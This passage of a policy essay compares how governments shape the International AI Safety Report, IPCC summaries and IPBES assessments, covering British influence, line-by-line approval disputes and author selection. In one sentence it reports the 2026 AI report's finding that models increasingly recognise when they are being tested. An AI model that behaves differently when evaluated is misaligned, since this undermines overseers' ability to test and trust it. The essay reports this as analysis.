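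Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The United States gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's questions. The government may have disliked something in the text, but a general retreat from international bodies seems at least as likely an explanation. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January, and it voted against the UN panel's members later in February.

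Backing the report commits a government to little. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of supporting governments. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home. The Australian government, for instance, summarises them on its *International AI safety report 2026* page and names its representative there. The American refusal somewhat reduced the report's authority but did not stop publication.

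### Testing for British priorities

The charge that a British-funded report reflects British priorities is largely right about how the project began. Britain set a narrow subject and gave the final say to Bengio, who had been warning publicly since the launch of ChatGPT that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has called such concerns "complete B.S." If the British government had commissioned LeCun on the same terms, it would probably have received a very different report, even without commenting on any drafts.

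It is harder to show that Britain influenced the later editions. The best available test is to compare their contents with the scope set at Bletchley.

| Risks with their own section | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable systems, loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labour markets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
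| Bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Global AI divide, market concentration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environment, privacy, copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

The first two editions covered much more than frontier risks. Bengio wrote in the interim edition that he wanted the next one to cover the environment and the global AI divide (unequal access to the technology's benefits) in more detail. The 2026 edition has no section on either, though it reports how unevenly people in different regions use AI.

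The timing gives the charge some support. Two of Bengio's advisers were appointed for the 2026 edition's planning period, from February to July 2025. That February, the British government renamed its institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's staff ran the secretariat throughout, and the new edition no longer had a section on bias.

But other countries were also changing their emphasis. A Lawfare podcast discussed whether the Paris summit of February 2025 had marked a formal shift from AI safety to AI security. Writers and nominees from several countries could have moved in the same direction without British prompting.

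Bengio says the narrower scope followed "extensive consultation". He argues that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements the UN panel's work. The 2026 edition also cites the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised concerns such as fairness and privacy but singled out risks from frontier AI. On this account, the narrower scope was a return to the report's original mandate.

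The point about the UN panel has some merit. The panel's preliminary report covered human rights, the environment and child safety, among other subjects, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But the 2026 edition left these subjects to a panel that had not yet met or produced anything. Bengio's foreword also doesn't name the people consulted. At least one government nominee, Seoighe, had earlier asked for more on human rights and AI's effects on society.

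Other parts of the 2026 edition fit the charge less well. It kept labour markets and added human autonomy, neither of which is mainly a security subject. The British minister hopes in the foreword that a shared understanding of AI will "enable adoption", yet the report leaves most of AI's benefits outside its scope. It also found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. That finding is awkward for an institute whose work includes such tests, although the institute could also use it to argue for a bigger budget.

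*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms (2025)* criticizes the January 2025 edition for focusing primarily on technical ways of reducing risk. That focus might suit a technical government institute, but a team with many computer scientists could have written the same chapter without being prompted by it. The 2026 edition added a section on how society can withstand harm from AI.

About a third of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition worked for organisations based in Britain. This could reflect the secretariat's contacts or the large number of AI safety researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and London, so the list of writers doesn't settle the question either.

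Britain clearly influenced the choice of subject and chair, but it is impossible to tell from the published editions whether it also influenced the narrowing in 2026. The table of contents would look much the same whether the cause was Britain's change of policy or the reason the authors gave. A real test would need the review drafts, the comments and the writers' replies, none of which is public or required to be. The interim edition is the nearest substitute, but comparing it with later editions shows only what changed, not who asked for the changes.

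### Bengio's two roles and the next edition

Bengio now leads both international assessments of AI. He has the final say on the British-funded report, but on the UN panel he shares the chair and the majority decides. Amandeep Gill's UN office coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, and he was also the UN's nominee on the advisory panel for the first two editions of the British-funded report. Britain is not among the UN panel's named donors, so it cannot pressure that panel by withdrawing a gift.

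Having the same scientist chair both bodies should make it easier to divide the work and avoid repetition, but it also weakens each report as a check on the other. If both warn that people could lose control of AI, they may agree because of the chair's own view. Readers then have less reason to take the agreement as a sign that neither funder distorted the finding, even though the bodies are funded separately.

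Bengio is open about his positions. He is also scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that develops AI designed to be safer, which gives him an interest in how seriously governments take the risks. In Tech Policy Press, Tucker and colleagues called for an itemised declaration from each member of the UN panel. His would presumably list LawZero and the British commission, which are already public, and could add details that are not public, such as whether Britain pays him.

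The British government has promised the participating countries that it will provide the report's secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", but the promise includes no amount or end date. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), the press release for the second edition, still places the secretariat in the AI Security Institute and does not name a funder for a third. Unless another funder comes forward, the next edition will depend on Britain again.

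The UN panel is an obvious candidate for the report's long-term home. Moving there would end the report's reliance on one government, but the report would lose a steady source of staff and join a panel whose own funding and future are not secure. Governments would then have one international assessment of AI risk instead of two.

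## The climate panel: what line-by-line approval changes

Any of the IPCC's 195 member governments can delay approval of a sentence in the panel's summaries, but no government can do this to the International AI Safety Report. The panel has approved its summaries line by line for about three decades, and there are now enough drafts, comments and eyewitness accounts for researchers to count what governments change.

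### How governments approve a sentence

Three working groups write the IPCC's main reports, one each on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (cutting emissions). Each report runs to more than 1,000 pages and comes with a technical summary and a much shorter summary for policymakers. A synthesis report then combines the three and has its own summary for policymakers.

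A working group's co-chairs assemble a team to draft the summary, usually two authors from each chapter, and governments send written comments on the draft. Bayer and Crippa reported in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (2025) that governments sent 4,954 comments on the 2022 mitigation summary, about 115 per page. The drafting team then has roughly two weeks to revise, according to *The Politics of Approval*, and governments often receive the result a day or even an hour before the session opens. Organisers time the release carefully, because an early one gives governments time to prepare strong objections and a late one starts the meeting with complaints about the lack of time.

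The approval session usually lasts about five days and several nights. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a screen that shows the draft with the current passage highlighted. The scientists who wrote the passage join the chair on the podium and explain the evidence. When delegates propose changes, the chair presses them for exact wording, and the scientists say whether the underlying chapter supports it. The opening sentences can take hours because delegates don't need expertise to comment on an introduction.

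If delegates cannot agree, the chair sends the passage to a contact group, a side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Smaller disputes go to a "huddle" at the back of the hall or in a corridor. The objecting governments work on new wording with the authors and sometimes send a photograph of it home for instructions. The passage then returns to the main room, where it is approved when nobody asks to speak. A delegation that missed the side meeting can reopen the whole argument at this stage.

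De Pryck and Hulme (2022) write in *Governmental Approval* that governments cannot in practice rewrite a statement without the consent of the panel's authors, because doing so would expose the panel to severe criticism. The panel's authors can therefore refuse wording that their chapters do not support. But they cannot ensure that a well-supported sentence stays in, because a single government can block it until the others agree to delete it.

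Authors have some informal leverage. In 2014, when governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis summary, several authors threatened to resign, and the delegates found a compromise the next day. In 1995, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection rather than be the only country named in a footnote. Both sides also want to leave with a document. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, said in AFP's *To counter climate denial, UN scientists must be 'clear' about human role* (2025) that only one summary, in 1995, had ever failed to win approval at its session.

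Apart from minor edits, the panel may change the chapters after the session only to make them consistent with the summary, and it must identify those changes in writing, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet.

### Berlin, April 2014

The best-known dispute over a summary took place in Berlin, where governments met to approve the mitigation report while they were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set emission targets only for developed countries, and governments disagreed about whether the new treaty should keep that division.

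The authors' draft cut across the old country categories by sorting countries into four income groups, from high to low, in its text and figures. The Center for American Progress found this by comparing a leaked draft with the approved version. Many developed countries wanted to reconsider the old categories, while some developing countries with growing economies and emissions wanted to keep them. A contact group failed to resolve the dispute over three days, so governments deleted the figures and all the related paragraphs. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) counts three deleted figures and ten deleted panels within figures, while *The Politics of Approval* counts four deleted figures.

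Opponents of the income groups worried that policymakers would use the summary in the treaty negotiations. They objected to the likely use of the figures, and their objection would have applied even if every number was correct.

Governments also cut most of the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on that subject with Zou Ji, described the process in a letter to the co-chairs, which he published as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). The plenary reached his section at about 10 p.m. on the last Friday. The delegates would not discuss it in the main room, so the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to produce something acceptable. Several of its members, perhaps most, said they were climate treaty negotiators. The group removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable, including nearly all the examples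 and explanations, and the plenary approved the rest at about 3 a.m.

Stavins said that almost 75% of the text was lost. Mach and colleagues measured a loss of 66%, from 677 words to 233. Stavins started from the version completed that week, whereas Mach and colleagues started from the draft that governments had reviewed earlier, which may explain the difference.

The deleted material stayed in the chapters and the technical summary. Stavins stressed this and urged people to read those instead. But few people outside the field read a whole chapter. Governments had also removed the summary's references to the chapter material on country groups, so a minister who read only the summary would not have known that material existed.

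In their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), the three co-chairs acknowledged the deletions but called the summary scientifically credible because its authors had agreed to the approved text. That is a reasonable defence of the sentences that survived, but it does not answer the complaint about omissions, since a summary can be entirely true and still leave out what its readers most need. According to RenewEconomy, the approved version also put more emphasis on justice and sustainability than the draft had, and less on the need for countries to cooperate.

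Participants disagreed about who was responsible. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher and one of the authors, said that officials had "mutilated" the summary and that a coalition led by Saudi Arabia had tried to hide its members' part in rising emissions, according to King's *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*. Stavins refused to blame any country or group, writing that nearly all the delegates in his contact group had behaved the same way. Both may be right, because they were describing different passages. Dialogue Earth's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary* reported that developing countries had opposed the emissions graphs, while rich countries, including the United States, had objected to other text.

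### The argument in *Science*

In July 2014, some of the authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, with several commentaries on what had happened. According to National Geographic (2014), Brad Wible, who introduced them, mentioned a fear that the deletions marked "an overstepping of political interests", but noted that some observers wanted governments more involved in writing the summaries.

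The contributors divided along similar lines. David Victor and two co-authors wanted the panel to draw more attention to its chapters and technical summaries, which governments are less likely to have toned down. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha thought scientists and governments should keep producing the summary together, and that authors should pay more attention to how governments would read it. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the mitigation group, wrote his contribution with Jan Minx, who had run the group's support unit. The Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* quotes Edenhofer attributing the difficulty to the "entanglements of facts and values". He said the authors had tried to state their assumptions openly and that this approach "came under attack in Berlin".

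The dispute was partly about whether a way of grouping countries is a scientific finding. Each country's emissions are a matter of fact, but an author has to choose whether to add them up by income, region or treaty status, and each choice makes different countries look responsible. Before the session, one reviewer had suggested that rich and poor people, or multinational companies, might be better units than countries. Governments therefore had a fair reason to question the income groups. But this was a better reason to print two or three groupings side by side than to print none, which left policymakers with less information than any of the alternatives would have.

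### What changes between draft and final text

The Berlin session was unusual. Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments reviewed with the approved versions for all eight summaries of the 2007 and 2013–14 assessment rounds, and found that every summary got longer.

| Summary | Growth in words | Words deleted per 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| 2007, physical science | 25% | 7 |
| 2007, impacts | 17% | 47 |
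| 2007, mitigation | 53% | 11 |
| 2007, synthesis | 31% | 17 |
| 2013, physical science | 20% | 13 |
| 2014, impacts | 25% | 12 |
| 2014, mitigation (Berlin) | 27% | 33 |
| 2014, synthesis | 35% | 9 |

Only two of the eight summaries had heavy deletions, and both came out of especially tense sessions. Subject alone did not determine what was deleted. In 2014, governments deleted a box on the climate treaty's central objective from the synthesis summary, but a box on the same objective in the impacts summary survived long discussion and grew by a third. Mach and colleagues think that how the chairs managed each session partly explains the difference.

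The added words are harder to judge. In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, De Pryck (2021) used ethnographic methods to study how governments and authors approved the 2014 synthesis summary. She concluded that they reached consensus on the document as a whole and not on each statement, because everyone wanted to see their own perspective somewhere in it. On this account, a summary grows partly because adding a sentence for one side is easier than removing a sentence from the other. *The Politics of Approval* suggests that some governments may have wanted the 2022 mitigation summary to be too long to circulate widely. The length alone cannot show this, because by Bayer and Crippa's count the text had already grown from 17,359 to 22,212 words when its authors responded to written comments.

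Sometimes the extra words protect a finding. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the total carbon dioxide that humanity has released so far, which determines roughly how much the planet warms. The topic was reportedly the last part of that year's summary to win approval, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea of a carbon budget spread. The references stayed in, and the passage grew from 145 words to 275.

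Few revisions to the panel's 2014 impacts summary changed how strongly a statement was qualified. Mach and colleagues sorted all 886 revisions by purpose, giving most of them two purposes each. Changes to qualification made up about 5% of the purposes before the approval session and 6% during it. But these percentages don't measure the importance of each change, and a single word can matter a great deal. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed removing "very" from the finding that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. In 2022, observers recorded Saudi Arabia asking seven times to insert "unabated" in sentences about cutting emissions. The word limits a statement to emissions that are not captured, so it allows for continued burning of fossil fuels with capture equipment.

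Line-by-line approval also makes some passages clearer. In 2022 the United States asked why solar panels supplied 3% of the world's electricity and onshore wind 6%, when the installed capacity of each was about the same. The authors replaced a vague sentence with the explanation that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity from the same capacity. The evidence on readability from the eight earlier summaries is mixed. Four of the eight became easier to read on a standard measure based on the length of words and sentences, and only one got worse on a measure of how explicitly a text connects its ideas.

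Two-thirds of the 886 revisions came before the session, when authors were answering written comments and working mostly on clarity and scientific rigour. During the session, changes more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy. These results call for caution because the researchers were judging the purposes of revisions to their own text. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that produced the summary, and has called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. The "policy relevance" category could also include many politically motivated changes. In addition, the researchers chose the summary they knew best, which was not one of the two with heavy deletions.

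*The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026), a newer study from outside the panel, traced what happened to the written comments on the 2022 mitigation summary. Research assistants compared the text before and after revision to check whether each comment had led to a change. Of the 3,646 comments left after excluding purely editorial ones and those too broad to trace, the panel's authors accepted 31% in some form, and 8% led to a deletion. These figures show substantial government influence before the approval session began, but not its direction, since the American question about solar power counts as a success in the same way as a request to weaken a finding.

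Comparing drafts also misses proposed sentences that governments blocked. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC Summary*, in 2023 Saudi Arabia blocked a line proposed by Finland that named fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. That line would appear in neither the authors' draft nor the final summary.

### Caution before governments object

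Cautious wording in a summary may come from its authors rather than from a government. Some authors who expect objections censor themselves, but De Pryck and Hulme note that others decide to fight for a statement. The scientists who wrote the carbon budget chapter had heard rumours of opposition, so they made sure they could support every sentence.

Ordinary scientific review can have a similar effect. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on one co-author's experience of writing an IPCC chapter on health, suggests that authors may avoid clear statements after receiving critical review comments. Many of those comments come from other scientists. A specialist who can think of an exception will ask for a qualification, and after several rounds a plain sentence may have four or five qualifications.

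Maria Ressa said that compromise among scientists had moderated the UN AI Panel's first report, even though no government had to approve it. Ending government approval of the climate summaries would therefore not necessarily produce blunter reports.

### Whether approval binds governments

The political case for approval depends on governments standing by what they approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved its latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents".

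The strongest test came in 2018. In October, governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of global warming. The United States approved it too, but added a statement to the meeting record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference in December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The Trump administration was in office for both meetings, so a change of government cannot explain why the United States approved the summary but opposed welcoming the report.

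Line-by-line approval has not bound later governments to the findings any better. American delegates took part in approving the panel's most recent assessment, which called human responsibility for climate change unequivocal. AFP reported that by December 2025, President Trump was calling climate change a hoax and his government had stopped taking part in the panel's work.

The defence holds in a weaker form, because approval seems to make a finding more awkward to reject, although a determined government can still reject it. The four governments opposed welcoming the 2018 report because they feared that others would use it to demand stronger action. They would have had little reason to object if an approved report carried no weight. Campaigners have also used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy, relying on the summaries' political status.

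A UN environment report that also needed government approval for its summary shows what can happen when scientists refuse to compromise. The United States, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia opposed its conclusions and the scientists would not change them, so the report came out with no summary, according to e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates 'Hijack the Process', Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*. The scientists kept their findings but lost the endorsement of every government. Britain then issued a statement of support on behalf of 28 other countries, declaring that "science is not negotiable".

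### Whether the funders pressed hardest

The outcome in Berlin fits the power to block text much better than the power to withhold money. Developed countries generally wanted to move away from the Kyoto categories, but governments that wanted to keep the old division got the income groups removed from the summary. If money decided what stayed in, the United States, as a major funder, should have done better. Stavins reported that one or two countries had been enough to remove a sentence in his contact group, whose delegates came from rich and poor countries alike.

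The record of who speaks supports the same conclusion. *The Politics of Approval* counts interventions in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports on the three working group sessions of 2021 and 2022. The EU and its members made 24% of them, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Three small Caribbean states together made 6%, often in support of the climate reports' authors. Japan spoke far less than India, although it sends the largest delegation to the synthesis sessions on average.

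These figures measure only activity, though, and a government that speaks often may still have its objections rejected. A proper test would compare each member's payments with the objections it won. Researchers can find the payment figures, but the Bulletin does not attribute remarks to countries when it reports on contact groups and huddles, where governments settle many of the hardest disputes.

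Wealth may matter more at the drafting stage. Crippa and Bayer found that authors were more likely to accept a comment from the government of the country where they worked. Their model predicts a 43% chance of acceptance when none of a passage's academic authors work in the commenting country, and 63% when about a third do. The model accounts for differences between countries and between passages, so the result does not simply reflect better comments from rich governments. The link between where authors worked and deletions was weaker.

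Crippa and Bayer attribute this favouritism to academics' careers, since home governments award research money and prestigious appointments. They found no such favouritism among authors who worked for ministries, companies or other international bodies, which counts against the idea that governments were giving orders. But their explanation is unproven. When they showed 167 IPCC authors invented comments with the country's name varied at random, academics did not favour their own government. Crippa and Bayer suggest that authors may behave differently when they decide alone and cannot use the underlying report to justify their decision.

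Rich countries have more authors on the drafting teams, and some of them also pay for a technical support unit. *The Politics of Approval* describes how funding a unit lets a government's delegates learn how the process works, get to know the people running it and hear about problems early. The government may then have fewer sentences in the draft to object to, although it does not get a second vote in the approval session.

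## The biodiversity platform: choosing authors and agreeing the summary

IPBES approves its summaries much as the IPCC does, line by line and by consensus. It recruits authors differently, because its rules reserve most places for government nominees.

### Who becomes an author

After the plenary commissions an assessment, the secretariat invites nominations from governments and other organisations, such as universities and conservation groups. The platform's Multidisciplinary Expert Panel then selects the authors. It may choose at most a fifth of them from the other organisations' nominees. The IPCC has no such quota, and no government is entitled to a seat on the UN AI Panel.

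Government nominees don't have to work for the government or share its views, and many work at universities. But scientists whose home government declines to nominate them must compete for the smaller share of places, and outsiders will rarely learn whom a ministry passed over.

Member governments also elect the expert panel, whose 25 scientists serve three-year terms. The panel has to balance authors by region and sex and cover the necessary disciplines, including the social sciences and Indigenous and local knowledge. It depends heavily on the nominations it receives. In February 2026, external reviewers told the plenary that participation in IPBES was unbalanced and recommended a more diverse expert panel. The panel's response mentioned promoting diversity at the nomination stage, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 February 2026*.

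Future Earth's *IPBES 12th Plenary* reports that 79 experts from 35 countries and regions worked on the assessment of business and biodiversity, which governments approved that month. Its leadership was less varied. IPBES's *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment of the impact and dependence* (2026) lists three co-chairs and twelve coordinating lead authors, who each help to run a chapter. Six of these 15 are British or American, three are Latin American, two are African, and the only one from Asia is Japanese. *IPBES 12 Highlights*, by Bansard, Bertram and colleagues (2026), reports that the African governments complained at the opening of the session that IPBES had too few African experts and that the assessment's examples did not reflect the realities of African businesses.

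Money affects who can take part. As at the IPCC, authors work unpaid. The platform's trust fund pays for travel by authors from developing countries and economies in transition, while those from richer countries need an employer or government to pay. Scientists from poorer countries depend on what other governments put into the fund. An Indigenous forum told the same session that Indigenous Peoples lacked funding to attend. The plenary responded by urging nominating governments, and others able to pay, to fund more participation by Indigenous Peoples and young people. That could help, but would also make those participants dependent on the governments that nominated them.

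Governments also support the units that help the authors. Japan, for example, promised to continue its in-kind support for the technical unit on scenarios and models. The business assessment's unit had only three people, so a host that withdrew even one would slow the work considerably.

### Company employees as authors

The platform's best-known dispute over authors concerned one of its first assessments, on pollinators and food production, which had to judge how far pesticides harm bees. In December 2014, Hochkirch and colleagues objected in *Nature* that employees of agrochemical companies were among the lead authors, and called for rules on who could hold that role.

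Company scientists know about safety tests that their employers have never published, so an assessment written without them may miss evidence. But the authors could get that evidence by asking for it or by sending the companies a draft to review, without having employees help write the conclusions about their own company's products.

The plenary adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in January 2015, after the expert panel had chosen the pollinator authors. The letter in *Nature* probably did not prompt the policy, because governments receive draft decisions well before a session and the letter had appeared only a few weeks earlier. The policy requires people in leading roles to declare their financial and professional interests. A committee then decides whether these amount to a conflict, and working for a company does not automatically disqualify anyone.

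The pollinator summary that governments approved in February 2016 reported evidence that neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides, harmed wild pollinators at the levels found in fields. It described the evidence on managed honeybee colonies as conflicting. A manufacturer would have welcomed only the second statement. Readers cannot tell from the published text whether company employees influenced either statement, because researchers outside the industry also disagreed about honeybees.

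IPBES still accepts authors from business. The official record of its 2026 business summary (IPBES, 2026) lists an author from the Swiss branch of Robeco, an asset manager. Another of the assessment's leading authors is a director at The Biodiversity Consultancy, which advises companies on biodiversity. The firm's article *The IPBES Assessment* describes the message that businesses can begin without perfect data as "reassuring". That message may well be right, but it also suits a firm that sells help to businesses that are just starting. Authors have also come from government agencies. IPBES's *Summary for Policymakers of the Thematic Assessment Report on the Interlinkages* (2024), which covers biodiversity, water, food and health, lists one from the US Agency for International Development.

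### Windhoek, December 2024

That 2024 summary came from the "nexus assessment", which studied how biodiversity, water, food and health affect one another. Governments met in Windhoek, Namibia, to approve it along with a second summary, and spent twice as long on it as they had planned. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024*, the most contentious subjects were meat consumption, armed conflict as a cause of biodiversity loss, and subsidy reform and its effects on trade. Delegates also argued about whether to put climate change in the title.

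Those who wanted to add climate change to the title said it was the only one of the linked subjects missing. Others insisted on the title that governments had agreed when they commissioned the work, and IPBES's *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of the interlinkages among biodiversity* (2024) kept it. This did not water down the findings, because the dispute concerned only the title and the key messages still covered climate change. Delegates also deleted a reference in the key messages to the Global Biodiversity Framework, the 2022 agreement to halt and reverse the loss of nature, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *IPBES 11 Highlights* (2024). The deletion removed a link between the science and a political commitment but did not weaken the science.

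Another dispute resembled the one in Berlin over income groups. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 December 2024* records that a regional group and some individual members objected to terms that singled out some developing countries, on the grounds that all developing countries faced difficulties in this area. The objection was partly factual, but it also suited richer developing countries, which would prefer to stay in the same category as poorer ones.

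Some delegates said afterwards that the negotiations had watered down the assessment's main messages (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024). Their opinion has some weight because they had watched the text change. But some of them may have made proposals that failed, and the reported complaint does not identify any weakened sentence. A reader could check it by comparing the authors' draft and the approved text with the chapters, starting with the disputed passages on meat and subsidies.

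The conditions for defending the text were poor. The platform's chair, David Obura, and the working group's co-chair both deplored attacks by some participants on the scientific accuracy of the authors' work. The talks also ran so late that many of the main contributors had to leave, and authors can refuse an unsupported change only if someone who knows the evidence is still there.

Observers from an association of environmental economists were more complimentary. In *Summary of Key Themes and Observations from the IPBES Meeting*, Groom, Kontoleon and colleagues (2025) praised the skill of the chairs and authors, and wrote that delegates had debated every word to ensure clarity, shared understanding and "alignment with diverse political and ideological standpoints". The first two aims make a summary more useful, but the third is harder to reconcile with neutrality, because it means that a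 different set of governments would have produced a different text.

### Manchester, February 2026

Delegates at the next session, in Manchester, had only the business summary to approve. Many hoped this would be easier because the summary was mostly about methods for measuring how businesses affect and depend on nature. The authors had already answered more than 6,000 reviewer comments. The draft had grown to about 14,000 words, although governments had set a limit of 8,500 when they commissioned it. The authors said their latest edits in response to governments had added to its length.

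Readers can use the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily reports to follow several passages from the draft to the approved version. The reports have two limitations as evidence. They do not name the countries that spoke in the working group, so nobody can use them to compare a government's payments with its success in the negotiations. The IPBES secretariat also paid for the Bulletin's coverage of the meeting, although the Bulletin's writers say they alone are responsible for the content.

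#### Harmful money, by sector

The draft's second key message gave figures for public subsidies that damage nature, broken down by sectors such as agriculture and fossil fuels. Some delegates wanted to delete the sector figures to simplify the message. Another suggested replacing the figures with newer ones from the UN Environment Programme, published after the authors finished the assessment. Some delegations warned against using data that the chapters did not contain.

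By the third day of talks on the text, delegates had agreed to use the new figures but give only totals in the key message. Some had accepted this because they understood that the sector figures would appear in the longer background messages. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 February 2026* recorded that other delegations then asked to delete them there too. The next day, the authors offered to name the sectors without the amounts. One member objected to naming any sector and proposed putting the details in chapter 5, with a footnote directing readers there, according to the Bulletin's *Daily report for 7 February 2026*.

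The approved summary follows that proposal almost exactly. It puts the money flowing into activities that directly harm nature at $7.3 trillion in 2023, about 33 times the $220 billion that went to conservation and sustainable use. It then mentions only "considerable differences between business sectors", and a footnote refers readers to chapter 5 and the UN report for the numbers.

This is the clearest case of watering down at Manchester. The authors had the information and wanted to use it, but it was left out of the summary because governments objected. The footnote makes the loss less serious than in Berlin, where governments also removed the references to the chapter material. But a finance minister who reads only the summary will learn that some sectors receive much more of the harmful money than others, but not which ones.

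The new totals are better classed as a correction because they brought the summary up to date, but they came from a report published too late for the assessment's ordinary review.

#### Subsidies and trade

The draft stated that trade-distorting subsidies had significant repercussions for developing countries. Some members doubted that the chapters supported this and wanted to delete the sentence. Others wanted to keep it because it was one of the few passages about developing countries' special situation.

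The authors explained that they had combined two findings. Chapter 1 concluded that environmentally harmful subsidies could distort trade. Chapter 6 reported that trade-distorting subsidies hurt "low income and poorly resourced producers". That group is not the same as developing countries, since rich countries also have poor farmers. A delegate suggested using Chapter 6's phrase, but others opposed the change.

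In the approved sentence, subsidies that both support harmful activities and distort trade "can have important economic repercussions for all countries ...". The new opening is closer to chapter 1, and "can" is a fair qualification for a claim that combines two passages. But the sentence still refers to countries, whereas chapter 6 referred to producers. It is therefore partly a correction and partly a compromise that kept the original mistake, which this time favoured those who wanted the stronger statement.

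#### Human rights and consent

Governments strengthened the text on human rights. The draft of the first key message described the decline of nature as a threat to the economy, financial stability and human wellbeing, but did not mention rights. One delegation wanted the message to call the decline a threat to human rights too. The authors would have preferred to deal with the subject elsewhere in the summary, but the approved message adds that the decline has "implications for human rights", which is milder than the delegation wanted.

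The passages on Indigenous Peoples are harder to judge. Delegates disagreed about whether businesses "must respect" or "can seek" the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous Peoples and local communities before starting or greatly changing their activities. They settled on wording from the authors that businesses "should recognize and respect" such consent, along with these groups' rights "in accordance with national legislation". A company working where the law requires no consent could read the last phrase as permission to go ahead without it. But the change can't be classified as watering down or correction, because the evidence in a scientific chapter cannot determine what companies ought to do. After the approval, the Indigenous forum criticised the summary for not recognising rights to self-determination.

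#### How much responsibility businesses have

In the fourth key message, governments replaced a milder heading with a statement that all businesses "have a responsibility to address their impacts and dependencies". They then spent much of a day discussing how far that responsibility extends. The draft described the appropriate level as "a societal decision", and several delegates feared businesses would use this phrase to avoid accountability. Most seemed ready to replace it with a statement that the scale of a business's impacts and dependencies can inform its level of responsibility, but one member insisted on keeping "societal decision".

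The approved text includes both ideas, and a footnote ties the societal decision to "globally agreed goals and national contexts, including policy, laws and regulations". One government thus preserved a phrase that many others disliked. This change cannot be classified either, because the authors had written the phrase themselves and who should decide a company's duties is a political question.

A change to the heading of the second key message deserves more criticism. According to the draft, the conditions in which businesses operate "are not compatible with achieving a just and sustainable future". After members asked for more nuance, the authors proposed "not always compatible", and governments accepted it. Some nuance was reasonable, because the assessment found that businesses can already profit from some actions that help nature. But "not always" suggests that the conditions are usually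 fine, while the summary also rates it as "well established" that current conditions do not support the change needed to halt biodiversity loss. The change watered down the heading, even though the authors proposed it, because the new wording is weaker than the evidence.

#### Smaller changes

| Draft or earlier wording | Agreed wording | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses fail to act because they lack awareness | They fail to act "in part" for this reason | Correction: the summary also blames poor incentives |
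| Authors avoided their chapter's statement that businesses "must" weigh trade-offs | Businesses "have to" weigh them | Correction that made the text stronger |
| Exact shares of Indigenous land under pressure | "Approximately" and "nearly" added | Correction: there are few studies |
| "Requiring" businesses to disclose information | Sharing information, "including through disclosure mechanisms" | Probably watering down |
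| A need to repurpose capital | A need to "align" financial flows | Cannot be classified: a recommendation, not a finding |

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 5 February 2026* notes that the disclosure change came after a few delegates complained about a "prescriptive tone". The complaint was reasonable, since the platform exists to inform policy, not set it. But according to the approved summary, regulation has driven most of what businesses have done so far about their negative impacts. If that is right, information that businesses must disclose will probably be more complete than information they choose to share, and the draft was closer to the evidence than the approved wording.

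The authors rejected many proposals outright. They found no evidence for adding technology "transfer" to a sentence about data, and they refused to state that larger companies have larger impacts, because size is a poor guide to impact. But persistence sometimes worked. When the authors excluded a list of alternative economic models, including "degrowth", from the final key message, members had it put in the background messages instead. When the authors said they had not found that citizen science creates business opportunities, delegates wrote a broader sentence about civil society's role in producing data. Government pressure made some passages bolder and others more cautious.

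### Whether the summary improved

Most participants thought the negotiations had improved the text. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026*, Luthando Dziba, the platform's executive secretary, told governments that their contributions had made the summary much better. The Democratic Republic of the Congo called it "almost perfect". Matt Jones, one of the assessment's co-chairs, welcomed the "co-creative" process. Obura had similarly said at Windhoek that the tough negotiations had amplified the authors' work.

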